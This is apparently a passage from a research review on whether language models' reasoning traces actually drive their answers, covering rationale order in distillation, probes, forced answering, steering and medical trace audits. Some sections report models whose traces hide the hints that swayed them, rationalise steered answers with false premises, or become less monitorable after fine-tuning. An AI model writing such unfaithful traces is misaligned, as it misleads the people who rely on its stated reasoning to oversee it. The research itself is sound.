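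The students answered before writing any reasons, so they evidently did not gain by reasoning at test time. Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that the rationale acts as extra supervision during training, for instance by teaching the student which words in the question matter. They also found that training GPT-2 with the rationale after the answer made it confident of the right answer at an earlier layer.

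The sample rationale in the paper begins "The answer is B because", which weakens the comparison between the two orders. A student model that learned to write such text before its formal answer was still giving its answer before its reasoning.

When the shuffled rationales came before the answer, however, all three students did far worse than with no rationale at all. The maze models in Valmeekam and colleagues' experiments had learned to solve mazes despite traces that belonged to another maze, but these students could not overcome the shuffled words. What they wrote before the answer therefore affected it, even if only by interfering with it.

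Later work has found similar benefits from putting the rationale last, though *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes the best position as unsettled. In *Efficient Reasoning Distillation*, Singh, Challagundla and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on about 900 examples to answer questions about film clips. It scored 36.3% after training on answers alone and 38.3% when a one- or two-sentence rationale followed each answer. With the rationale first, performance dropped and the model tended to pick the last option.

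When Singh and colleagues replaced the rationales with unrelated text of similar length, the score fell to 28.0%, below the untrained model's 30.3%. This is consistent with the shuffling result, because shuffling keeps the relevant words that unrelated text removes. Both findings fit the idea that the student learns more from which words accompany an answer than from the argument they make.

Sin and colleagues trained models only on the justification, with no credit for predicting the answer. The answers these models gave before any reasoning were still better than the untrained models' direct answers in 91% of the combinations tested.

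Su and colleagues ran the most relevant comparison for medicine. They took the free rationales that had hurt dementia prediction and moved them, unchanged, to after the label. The ROC-AUC scores in this experiment were:

| Training text | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label only | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Rationale, then label | 0.738 | 0.676 |
| Label, then rationale | 0.814 | 0.788 |

Moving the rationale removed the harm. Poor rationales did not seem to be the cause, since a clinical expert had rated a sample of them as medically accurate and faithful to the patients' records.

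### What it means if the reasons can come last

A student model that does as well when it gives the answer first does not need to write out reasons to reach that answer. The explanation that follows is post-hoc by construction, and leaving it out would not change the answer. The same student trained to write its reasons first might still use them. But when a model can do a task without written reasons, a good score does not show that it used the ones it wrote. Dementia prediction and everyday knowledge seem to be such tasks, but Yu and colleagues' arithmetic is not, at least for Qwen.

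In Su and colleagues' experiment, the student model did worse when the rationale came before the answer. If the rationale had no effect on the answer, this order should have done no harm, so the drop suggests that the rationales influenced the predictions and made them worse. The best model trained on free rationales raised 86 false alarms, compared with 26 for a model trained on labels alone. It often treated common risk factors, such as smoking or a high body-mass index, as sufficient evidence of future dementia. These factors make a convincing explanation when someone is already known to develop dementia, but many people who never develop it have them too.

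Su and colleagues blame a mismatch common in reverse traces, where the teacher knows the answer and the student doesn't. During training, the student can get the label from the teacher's rationale, but at test time it has to rely on its own rationale.

A student model may learn to make its decision at the start of the rationale. In a sample from the training data, the rationale for a man who later developed dementia opens by stating that he has several factors that "plausibly precede" it. A student that learns to write this way must predict the outcome in its first sentence, before discussing any evidence. Its final label would then depend on the trace, but the trace would serve to justify that initial prediction. Su and colleagues did not test this, and their stepwise format, which began by listing relevant events, did no better.

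The same mismatch could explain why the template hurt MedGemma. Berger and colleagues could check by retraining it on the same twelve-step traces with the labels moved to the front. If its accuracy recovered, the harm would come from making the model write the steps before it answered, not from their content.

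## When in a trace is the answer settled?

If a student model really predicts dementia in the first sentence of its rationale, cutting the rationale off there should give the same prediction as letting it finish. Researchers look for early answers mainly by interrupting the trace and making the model answer, or by trying to predict the final answer from the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for each token.

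### Interrupting the trace

In forced answering, researchers let the model write a full trace and then cut it off after a given sentence. They add a marker that ends the reasoning, followed by the opening of an answer, such as "The diagnosis is", and record what the model writes next. Doing this after every sentence gives a sequence of answers A(0), A(1), …, A(n), where A(0) is the answer with no trace and A(n) is the answer after all n sentences. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, define the last answer switch as

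t* = the largest i for which A(i) ≠ A(i+1),

or −1 if the answer never changes. From sentence t* + 1 onwards, the forced answer is always the final one.

Suppose a model writes seven sentences of 100 tokens each about the man with tearing chest pain:

| Sentences kept | Forced answer | After smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | heart attack | heart attack |
| 1 | heart attack | heart attack |
| 2 | dissection | heart attack |
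| 3 | dissection | heart attack |
| 4 | dissection | dissection |
| 5 | heart attack | dissection |
| 6 | dissection | dissection |
| 7 | dissection | dissection |

The forced answer changes between sentences 1 and 2, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6, so t* = 5, and only the last 100 tokens come after the final change. But the return to "heart attack" lasted only one sentence. Such brief flips are common, so Datta and colleagues also smooth the sequence by accepting a new answer only after it has held for a set number of sentences. If that number is three, "dissection" is accepted at sentence 4, t* falls to 3, and 300 tokens come after the final change.

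Averaged over four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B changed its answer in 32% of queries. When it did change, it wrote about 760 more tokens after the last switch. The tasks differed greatly, as the smoothed results show:

| Task | Answer never changed | Average number of changes | Tokens after the last change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a tool from a list | 98.8% | 0.02 | 856 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% | 0.61 | 867 |
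| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 0.41 | 107 |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 23.5% | 1.64 | 1,193 |

The figure of 760 matches the average of the last column if each task is weighted equally. Tool choice then counts as much as any other task, even though only about a dozen of its 1,000 traces changed. Without smoothing, the same average is about 550.

The paper's title therefore describes tool choice much better than mathematics. Cutting off every trace at the start lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by about 15 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions and about 60 points on the mathematics.

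### Reading the answer before the trace begins

Researchers can use a probe to look for an answer without interrupting the model. They run the model on several hundred questions, save its activations at one chosen token, and record the answer it eventually gives. They then train the probe, a small classifier, to predict that answer from the activations, and test it on new questions.

Cox and colleagues used a very simple probe on questions with two possible answers:

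w = average activation before "yes" answers − average activation before "no" answers

A new case scores high if its activation points in a similar direction to w. The activations come from the colon of "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the trace. The prompts also contained four worked examples with a consistent pattern of reasoning as a template for the model, so the traces are closer to templated ones than those in most studies of timing.

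They measured the probes by AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. The gains in the last column are averages over the five models:

| Task | AUC, lowest to highest model | Accuracy gained by writing a trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | 0.99 to 1.00 | −0.2 points |
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.99 to 1.00 | 1.2 points |
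| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 0.81 to 0.96 | 9.4 points |
| Does this conclusion follow logically? | 0.69 to 0.88 | 9.7 points |

The probes did best on the tasks where writing a trace helped least. Cox and colleagues infer that models work out the logic answers during the trace, but the differences between models don't fully fit this explanation. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points on logic by writing a trace, far more than any other model, yet its logic answers were the easiest for the probes to predict in advance. The model may have had a useful first guess that the trace then improved.

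Probes can also predict actions. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a model would call an external tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two reasoning models, which are trained to write long traces before answering. On two sets of requests, probes predicted the choice before the first token of the trace with an AUC above 0.9 for both models. The predictions got worse about 5% of the way into the trace, then recovered and were nearly perfect by the end. The choice the probes predicted before the trace matched the one they predicted at its end more than 80% of the time.

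This does not necessarily mean that the models had already chosen. Some requests came with no tools, and others with unsuitable ones. A probe could do quite well by detecting whether a suitable tool was available, since that largely determines what a sensible model will do.

### Pushing the answer the other way

Steering tests whether the model uses the information that a probe reads. Researchers add a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations while the model writes:

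new activation = old activation + α × w

A larger α pushes harder, and a negative α pushes towards "no". A hard push in any direction can disrupt a model, so Cox and colleagues compared steering along w with equally large pushes in random directions perpendicular to w. Steering along w often changed the answer, and in all five models it did so more often than the random pushes.

Steering changed the traces too. One steered model, asked whether "telling on people" is appropriate, equated it with whistleblowing and approved. Another correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then called that same statement implausible. A language model sorted a sample of 200 traces that had ended in wrong answers. In 47, the conclusion followed from a false premise. In 40, the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow, and 108 had both faults. When the same model sorted the sample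 again, it gave 81.5% of the traces the same label.

Esakkiraja and colleagues saw similar rationalisation. A user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Normally the model replied that it could not play music. When the researchers steered it towards a tool call, it still mentioned the mismatch in its trace, but then described setting the volume to 100 as the right thing to do. At the strongest setting, steering changed between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model, the set of requests and which way the model was steered. Steering along an unrelated direction changed none.

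Steering has two weaknesses as evidence of an early decision. First, both teams steered the model throughout the response, including at the tokens of the final answer, so they may have changed the answer there without altering any decision made before the trace. The invented premises in Cox and colleagues' traces count against this as the full explanation, since steering only the final answer would not have produced them. Second, steered traces show what a model can write when steering forces an answer on it, but not how often it rationalises without steering.

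One comparison suggests that the trace can play a part when steering changes a model's choice. Steering Qwen3-4B towards a tool call changed 62% of its choices on one set of requests when it wrote a trace, but only 29% when it answered directly. If the trace only justified a choice already made, steering should have worked about equally well without it. But a trace also gives the steering more tokens to act on, which could account for some of the difference.

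Reasoning models may also be harder to steer. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B, the probes were weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering worked hardly better than a random push. They suggest that these models determine more of their answers in the trace because reinforcement learning has trained them to use it. The tool-choice results show that this is not true of every reasoning model or every kind of decision. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports an experiment that removed the answer direction from the activations instead of adding to it. The removal changed whether the answer was correct in up to 23% of cases for one model on competition mathematics, and up to 55% for a larger reasoning model on a logic test.

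### Why difficulty matters

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared what can be read from a model's activations with what has appeared in its trace so far. They tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps.

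At each point in a trace, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways. The first was a probe on the activations of all the tokens so far, because probes on single tokens did no better than chance. The second was forced answering. For the third, they showed the partial trace to a separate language model, the monitor, and asked it whether the text had indicated an answer yet.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate almost from the start, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarised this by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose over the trace. If the monitor rose from 20% to 90% and the probe from 80% to 95%, for example, their slopes would be 0.70 and 0.15, a difference of 0.55. The measured differences were:

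| Model and test | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A difference near zero means only that the two accuracies rose at the same rate. A probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout would score zero. The contrast between the tests is much weaker for GPT-OSS than for DeepSeek-R1.

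The contrast probably arises because a model can recall the meaning of a historical term in a single pass, so its answer may be available before the trace begins. If a question needs a chain of intermediate results, the model may not have an answer until it has written some of them. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model answered school mathematics questions correctly 1.5% of the time with no trace, 14% after two steps, 27% after three and 56% after the full trace.

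Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. On MMLU-Redux, the probe could read the answer of the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 early in the trace. On a distilled version with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. Similarly, a large model might recall the diagnosis in a textbook case of aortic dissection, while a small one might need several steps to reach it, so a distilled medical model is worth testing in the same way.

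A model can also settle on an answer early when a question is far too hard for it. In Datta and colleagues' analysis of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, the model answered only 5.2% correctly, but its smoothed answer never changed in 49% of cases, compared with 27% on AIME 2026, where it answered 73% correctly. A stable answer may therefore be one the model can reliably get right or a guess it can't improve.

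Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that the point at which the answer is settled depended more on the model's family than on the task's difficulty. They forced an answer after every sentence and tracked the model's confidence. In GPT-OSS 20B's traces for competition problems, one sentence typically raised confidence 4.6 times as much as any other. They call this jump the commitment boundary. Depending on the task, it came after 13% to 23% of the trace in a Gemma model and after 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS 20B. These figures exclude questions that a model could answer correctly without a trace.

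### Does backtracking show a change of mind?

Long traces are full of phrases like "wait, let me reconsider", which might reflect real reconsideration or just habit. Boppana and colleagues found that in about two-fifths of DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces, the probe was at least 90% confident from beginning to end. In one of these, on the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the meaning and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence barely changed.

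Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations made up 2.0% of the steps in the confident traces and 4.5% in the others. In a question about Python 3, the probe's top prediction was at first an answer that was right for Python 2. The prediction changed when the difference between the versions came up at step 38 of the trace.

So these phrases are more common when the model's answer is uncertain. But the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in belief is overstated, since they appeared in the confident traces at nearly half the rate. Their timing also didn't reliably match the shifts. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to reconsider shortly after the probe's prediction had shifted as at other times, but on GPQA-Diamond it was not. In GPT-OSS, the phrases tended to come before the shifts. The results also depended on how large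 a shift the team required and how many steps they allowed between the shift and the phrase.

### An available answer is not a decision

The main objection to all these studies is that the model may not have settled on the answer they read from it. Forced answering always produces something, even if it is only the model's best guess so far. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, write that such methods "measure which answer is available, not when the model decided". In their tests on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Qwen3-14B had an answer available at every point, but its later answers were more accurate. It was right 50.4% of the time with no trace, and 60.0%, 70.8% and 76.6% of the time when stopped after 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens.

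A probe could also appear to detect a decision when the model is only about to name an option it is considering. Just before the model writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to write it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested this on invented logic puzzles with several candidate answers. It took activations from Qwen3.5-4B just before the model named a wrong candidate and trained separate probes to predict that candidate and the model's final answer. The probe for the next name was right 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% for guessing. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, hardly better than the 18.6% expected from guessing. This second probe did well only when the model was about to write the final answer, with accuracy rising from 18.2% sixteen tokens beforehand to 85.7% one token beforehand.

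The same paper includes a counterexample. On MMLU questions, with a different model and a probe that could use the whole trace so far, the final answer was easier to read than the next option, and it could be read before the trace had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time, so it was tracking the model's choice rather than the correct answer. Because Han and colleagues changed the task, the model and the probe together, they can't say which change reversed the result. Their objection is also weaker against probes applied before the trace begins, as in the studies by Cox and Esakkiraja and their colleagues, because the model is not about to write its answer at that point.

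*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a model has committed once its preferred answer matches the eventual one and no longer changes. This definition can place commitment much later than a probe does. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that in arithmetic the forced answer usually became correct and stayed correct only near the end of the trace.

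An answer that stays the same for the rest of a trace might still have changed if the later text had been different. Scalena and colleagues tested this on GPT-OSS 20B's traces for AIME problems by altering numbers after the commitment boundary and leaving everything up to it intact. The answer changed in only 5% of runs when they altered a fifth of those numbers, but in 28% when they altered half. They conclude that sentences after the boundary have little or no influence on the answer. That seems right for the sentences the model actually wrote, which mostly repeated or checked the result, but contrary evidence could still change the answer.

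Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, provides a smaller example. Asked the car-wash question 210 times, Qwen3-8B wrongly recommended walking in 194 runs. When the prompt gave it a role and required the four-step template that had helped Claude, it recommended walking every time, whether or not it wrote a trace first. With a user profile added to that prompt, it still recommended walking every time without a trace and about 85% of the time with one. Jo then used a second model, trained to answer questions about activations, to examine six of the ten runs that ended with the right answer. In five of the six, the second model still read "walk" just before the recommendation. If these readings are accurate, a wrong answer was available until very late and Qwen3-8B gave the right one anyway. But these are only six runs on one question, and the readings depended heavily on how Jo worded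 the query to the second model.

Timing is also weak evidence of the quality of the reasoning. *Drop the Act* (2026) points out that a valid proof may keep restating its result long after the answer is available, while a short, invalid argument may stop as soon as it has one. A late answer isn't proof of good reasoning either, because cutting a trace removes information along with the reasoning. In *CRoS* (2026), models rewarded for traces whose removal changed the answer wrote about 350 tokens or fewer, compared with 1,890 under ordinary rewards, and included less useful information. Their answers depended more on guessing, so the answers were more likely to change wherever the researchers cut the trace.

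The most relevant test of premature closure is whether a model corrects an early wrong answer. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reports that when researchers cut a trace partway and let the model write a new ending, wrong original answers changed more often than right ones. Carlon and colleagues took unfinished Qwen traces whose forced answer was wrong and let the model continue at length. Between 27% and 38% ended with the right answer, depending on the test conditions. The improvement was modest, since 20% to 30% came out right even when the model had to answer at once.

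Between 36% and 56% of the continued traces ended with the original wrong answer. Some of these models may have stopped weighing the alternatives, as in premature closure. Others may have lacked the knowledge to answer correctly, however carefully they considered the options.

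## Do students trained on expert traces choose first and justify afterwards?

In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on a stronger model's medical traces and checked whether it had learned to choose an answer first and write reasons to fit. After training, the student gave better answers and wrote many more false statements, but it settled on its answers slightly later.

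### Better answers, worse steps

The student was Qwen3-8B and the teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2. The teacher wrote two traces for each of 10,178 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams. It first tried each question without seeing the answer, and the team kept the traces that reached the correct option. If it got a question wrong five times in a row, the team showed it the correct option and asked for a trace leading to that option. These reverse traces made up 870 of the 20,356 in the final set, or 4.3%.

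The team then had the student answer 1,273 new questions 64 times each and took the most common answer to each. These answers were correct 74.7% of the time before training and 84.1% after it. The student's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely, so by the usual measures the training had worked.

For the audit, Jiang and colleagues took one trace per question, split it into steps, and had another model, Kimi-K2.6, label each step as correct, false or uncertain. They gave it only the question, the right answer and that one step, and instructed it to ignore tone and judge only the facts. Excluding uncertain steps, it labelled 30.6% of the student's steps as false before training and 50.3% after, compared with 17.3% of the teacher's. One wrong claim was enough to make a step false, so the 50.3% figure does not mean that half of the student's medical claims were wrong.

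In one example, the student chose the right option both before and after training, and both times it explained why another option was wrong. Its explanation was correct before training, but afterwards it confused an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it.

Two clinicians also labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them. One flagged errors in 22.8% of the steps written before training and 35.8% of those written after, and the other in 23.7% and 36.6%. The gap was about 13 points for both, smaller than Kimi's but in the same direction. Most of the errors they flagged were substantive medical falsehoods.

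Several checks make it unlikely that something other than factual accuracy explains Kimi's judgments. The student wrote more numbered lists before training and smoother prose afterwards, but the gap remained when the team had the steps rewritten to swap these styles (26.1% before training against 47.7% after). It also remained when the judge could not see the right answer (28.8% against 46.2%). On questions that the student answered correctly both times, the rate of false steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%, so keeping only traces with right answers would not have solved the problem.

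### How the answers could improve

Voting makes a small improvement look larger. If the right option gets 26 of 64 votes and a wrong one gets 30, moving three votes from the wrong option to the right one changes the result. Across all questions, the right option's share of the votes rose only from 71.4% to 76.2%. Training corrected 159 wrong results and made 40 right ones wrong. In 123 of the 159 corrected results, the right option had already been the runner-up. Training therefore mostly helped the student choose answers it had often been giving already.

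False steps became more common on the questions where voting improved and also on those where the student had been right all along. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the student learned which options to favour and how an expert explanation sounds, without acquiring the knowledge to support each claim. They repeated the experiment with other students on 500 questions, this time scoring a single answer to each:

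| Student | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | False steps before | False steps after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.6% | 74.4% | 29.7% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6% | 80.8% | 31.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8% | 84.2% | 22.8% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% | 73.6% | 31.2% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.6% | 67.6% | 56.5% | 49.1% |

The larger Qwen students had smaller increases in false steps, as one would expect if they had more medical knowledge. Mistral performed so poorly before training that the traces improved both its answers and its steps. On grade-school science questions, where explanations are short and closely tied to the answer, the share of false steps barely changed.

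*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) reports a result closer to the Mistral one, from fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter base model (one not yet trained to follow instructions) on medical traces. The share of steps that agreed with medical textbooks rose from 49.7% to 63.4%, but the average step did less to make the right answer predictable, with its score falling from 0.39 to 0.22. The model had learned more facts but also wrote more redundant steps. So training on medical traces does not always make a student's steps less accurate, and the effect seems to depend largely on what the student knew beforehand.

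### The traces written towards a known answer

The reverse traces are a likely cause of the added false steps, since Lee and colleagues had found that training on such traces can badly damage a student. Jiang and colleagues retrained Qwen3-8B without them and audited it on 500 questions. Averaged by question, false steps rose by 11.8 points, compared with 16.0 for the original student. The reverse traces account for about a quarter of the added errors, even though they were only 4.3% of the data.

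That quarter is a rough estimate. Its margin of error runs from 2.0 to 6.4 points, and the team trained each student only once. The reverse traces came from the questions that the teacher found hardest, so removing them also made the training set easier. The harm may have come partly from explanations of material the student couldn't follow.

Most of the increase remained. A student with a weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B, also had a smaller increase than the original student, although 11.0% of its training traces were reverse traces. Of this student's steps, 41.1% were flagged as false. Traces written without access to the answer can evidently also teach a student to write false steps.

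### Steps that weigh diagnoses

The share of steps flagged as false rose most in those that raise or weigh a possible diagnosis, from 31.1% to 61.8%. In other kinds of reasoning step, it rose by 16 to 20 points. The larger rise in diagnostic steps looks relevant to premature closure, because clinicians are supposed to keep alternatives open at those steps.

The size of this jump is doubtful, though. A judge that knows the right answer may too readily mark a sensible alternative as false. When Kimi could not see the answer, the increase was only from 33.2% to 43.3%, which could be due to chance. The team also sorted steps by keywords such as "consider" and "could be", so a change in style could have moved some steps between categories.

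The student also kept considering alternatives. Steps that proposed a diagnosis, ruled out an option or corrected an earlier claim made up 26.0% of its steps before training and 23.8% after. Its traces became shorter, and the number of false steps of these kinds per trace hardly changed. A student that had learned premature closure might still write such steps for show, so counting them can't settle whether the student chose its answer first.

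### Testing for answers chosen in advance

Jiang and colleagues tested more directly whether the student was choosing first. They forced the student to answer after every step and measured its probabilities for the four options. They then tracked the option it eventually chose, whether or not it was correct, and counted the answer as locked from the first point where that option led the runner-up by at least 0.5 and kept that lead.

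If training had taught the student to rationalise, its eventual answer should have become more probable before the trace and locked earlier. The opposite happened:

| Measure (average) | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the eventual answer before the trace | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Lowest probability of that answer during the trace | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Step at which the answer locked | 1.35 | 1.69 |
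| Steps with explicit backtracking | 6.8% | 8.2% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the trace is not merely decoration for an answer already chosen. Their results count against the idea that training made the student more likely to choose first, but they are weaker evidence that it reasons its way to its answers. A probability of 0.64 before the first word is far above the 0.25 expected from a guess among four options. The trained student's traces averaged seven steps in the main audit, so an answer that locks after 1.69 steps does so roughly a quarter of the way through. On many questions, the student could have been justifying an early answer both before and after training.

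The fall from 0.75 to 0.64 has another possible explanation. The student had trained on thousands of examples in which a trace came before the answer, so it was not used to answering immediately. It may have become worse at this without making better use of its traces.

The step audit can't fill this gap because it checked only whether each step was true, not whether the step affected the answer. Jiang and colleagues state this limit.

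Their experiment also did not use a template. The teacher wrote ordinary expert-style prose, and training made the student less likely to number its steps. A student that must fill in the same twelve headings for every X-ray might behave differently.

### Distilled models that need their traces

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models, students distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and instruction-tuned models, which had been trained on examples and human feedback to follow requests. All the models answered multiple-choice questions from law-school admissions tests and others on common sense, short mystery stories and graduate-level science.

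The distilled models changed their answer after the trace in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for reasoning models. Their confidence in the final answer rose during the trace, often sharply at the last step, while that of the instruction-tuned models usually stayed flat. Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that distilled models rely heavily on their traces, while the other two kinds often use theirs to justify an answer already chosen.

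The accuracy figures complicate this conclusion. These are the percentages for one model of each kind, all with 32 billion parameters, first without a trace and then with one:

| Task | Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | Qwen3, reasoning | R1-Distill-Qwen, distilled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common sense | 87, 86 | 85, 84 | 19, 86 |
| Reading comprehension | 87, 82 | 86, 89 | 86, 86 |
| Logic puzzles | 34, 36 | 32, 89 | 37, 80 |
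| Graduate-level science | 36, 47 | 42, 63 | 38, 61 |

Without a trace, the distilled model scored 19% on common-sense questions, about what guessing among five options would give, but 86% on a law-school reading comprehension test. The common-sense questions are unlikely to need a long chain of inference if the reading test does not, and the instruction-tuned Qwen model scored 87% on them when answering immediately. The distilled model had probably lost the habit of answering such questions directly. The two smaller distilled models scored close to chance on most tasks without a trace, and a model whose first answer is close to a guess will usually change it.

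So these models do need their traces, but partly because distillation seems to have made them worse at answering without one. The fall from 0.75 to 0.64 in Jiang and colleagues' student may be a milder case of this. The logic puzzles are better evidence of real inference, because no model did well on them without a trace, and traces raised both the reasoning model and the distilled model to 80% or more. This also shows that the reasoning model's traces helped substantially on questions that needed them.

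Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, offer some support from medicine. They asked six models to answer 150 MedQA questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then deleted each concept from the question and asked again. The answer changed for about a third of the concepts that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B named, and for 13% to 28% of those named by the other models. The differences are modest, and a few answers would have changed on a second attempt anyway.

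### Influence without honesty

A trace that shapes the answer can still leave out what shaped the trace. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added misleading hints to some questions, either a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option or a line of hidden-looking data that marked it as correct. They looked at cases where the model switched to the suggested option and asked whether the trace admitted why. A score of 1 would mean that it always did:

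| Kind of model | Professor's opinion | Marked answer in the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.01 to 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Reasoning | 0.40 to 0.42 | 0.33 to 0.72 |
| Distilled | 0.33 to 0.51 | 0.00 to 0.41 |

The two smaller distilled models almost never mentioned the marked answer they were given as a hint. Their confidence in that answer often grew step by step as they wrote the trace. If the hint alone had fixed their choice, they should have been confident from the start. In these cases, the trace helped the models reach the answer but did not disclose the hint's influence.

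The reverse also occurred on hard science questions, where the reasoning model QwQ-32B was often confident in the suggested option before it wrote anything, then acknowledged the hint in its trace. These traces had little effect on the answers but accurately described an important influence on them.

### Fine-tuning that weakens the trace

Other studies have found that fine-tuning makes traces less faithful, which seems to contradict the results for distilled models. In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) fine-tuned three models on medical, common-sense and mathematics questions. The training examples contained only the answers, except in mathematics. They then asked the models for traces and cut these short, replaced their later steps with dots, or paraphrased them.

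After training on MedQA or common-sense questions, Llama-3-8B was more likely than before to give the same final answer when most of its trace was missing, so the trace had less influence on the answer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed little, perhaps because larger models need smaller adjustments to learn a new task.

One printed example suggests that the Llama model had forgotten how to write a useful trace more than it had learned to rationalise. The patient had a painful eye and blurred vision. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote six varied steps that pointed to one kind of herpes infection, then chose another. After fine-tuning, it wrote step after step repeating that the pain or the blurred vision was serious and needed attention. Cutting such a trace short removes almost no information, so the answer is unlikely to change. The trace would therefore fail the test for faithfulness, even though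 it would hardly persuade anyone that the answer was right.

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, found a more complete loss. They fine-tuned four small reasoning models, which normally write a separate trace before responding, on chemistry questions without such traces. On new chemistry questions, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped producing any usable traces. Their accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%, so the scores alone would not have revealed the change.

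The loss spread to other subjects in some models. On school mathematics, Qwen3-8B still wrote a complete trace for 60% of problems. It got 98% of those right, compared with 80% of all problems. It could still reason well in a trace but did so less often.

A small change to the training prevented much of this damage. Developers often represent a missing trace as an empty block, and standard fine-tuning then rewards the model for leaving the block empty. When Twist and colleagues stopped rewarding the empty block, most of the models kept many more of their traces. Training on traces from a teacher worked even better for some models, but after this training Olmo-3-7B produced complete traces for only 22% of the mathematics problems.

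Twist and colleagues measured only whether a trace was present and complete. Their chemistry examples also included an explanation before the final answer, so some of the reasoning may have moved from the trace into the visible response. A missing trace therefore doesn't prove that the model stopped reasoning in writing.

Fine-tuning can also make a trace misleading without removing it. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, used reinforcement learning to shorten three models' traces, then tested whether a trace for one case helped an observer predict the model's answer to a similar case. The traces became less helpful in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the models' answers became less consistent.

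Their clearest example concerns diabetes. Olmo3-7B originally predicted the disease for every patient whose blood glucose was in the diabetic range and almost never for anyone else. Its traces correctly identified glucose as the deciding factor. After one form of this training, it also predicted diabetes for about half the patients with prediabetic glucose and a quarter of those with normal glucose. The traces still listed prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but the answers no longer followed glucose levels reliably. Even so, the shortened traces in this study generally still mentioned hints and users' opinions that had swayed the answer.

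### How these findings fit together

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the training examples. When the examples contain only answers, the model is trained to go straight from the question to the answer. It may then stop writing a trace, as in Twist and colleagues' experiments, or write one that its answer is less likely to depend on, as with Lobo and colleagues' Llama model. When each example has a trace before the answer, the student is trained to answer with the trace in its context. Its answers may come to depend on the trace, as the distilled models' answers do, even if many of the statements in the trace are false.

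Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested part of this explanation. They cut a model's traces off at many points and compared the probability of its final answer at each point with the probability after the full trace. The average difference was their score, and a score near zero means the trace made almost no difference to that probability. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final result lowered the score on 19 of 40 tasks.

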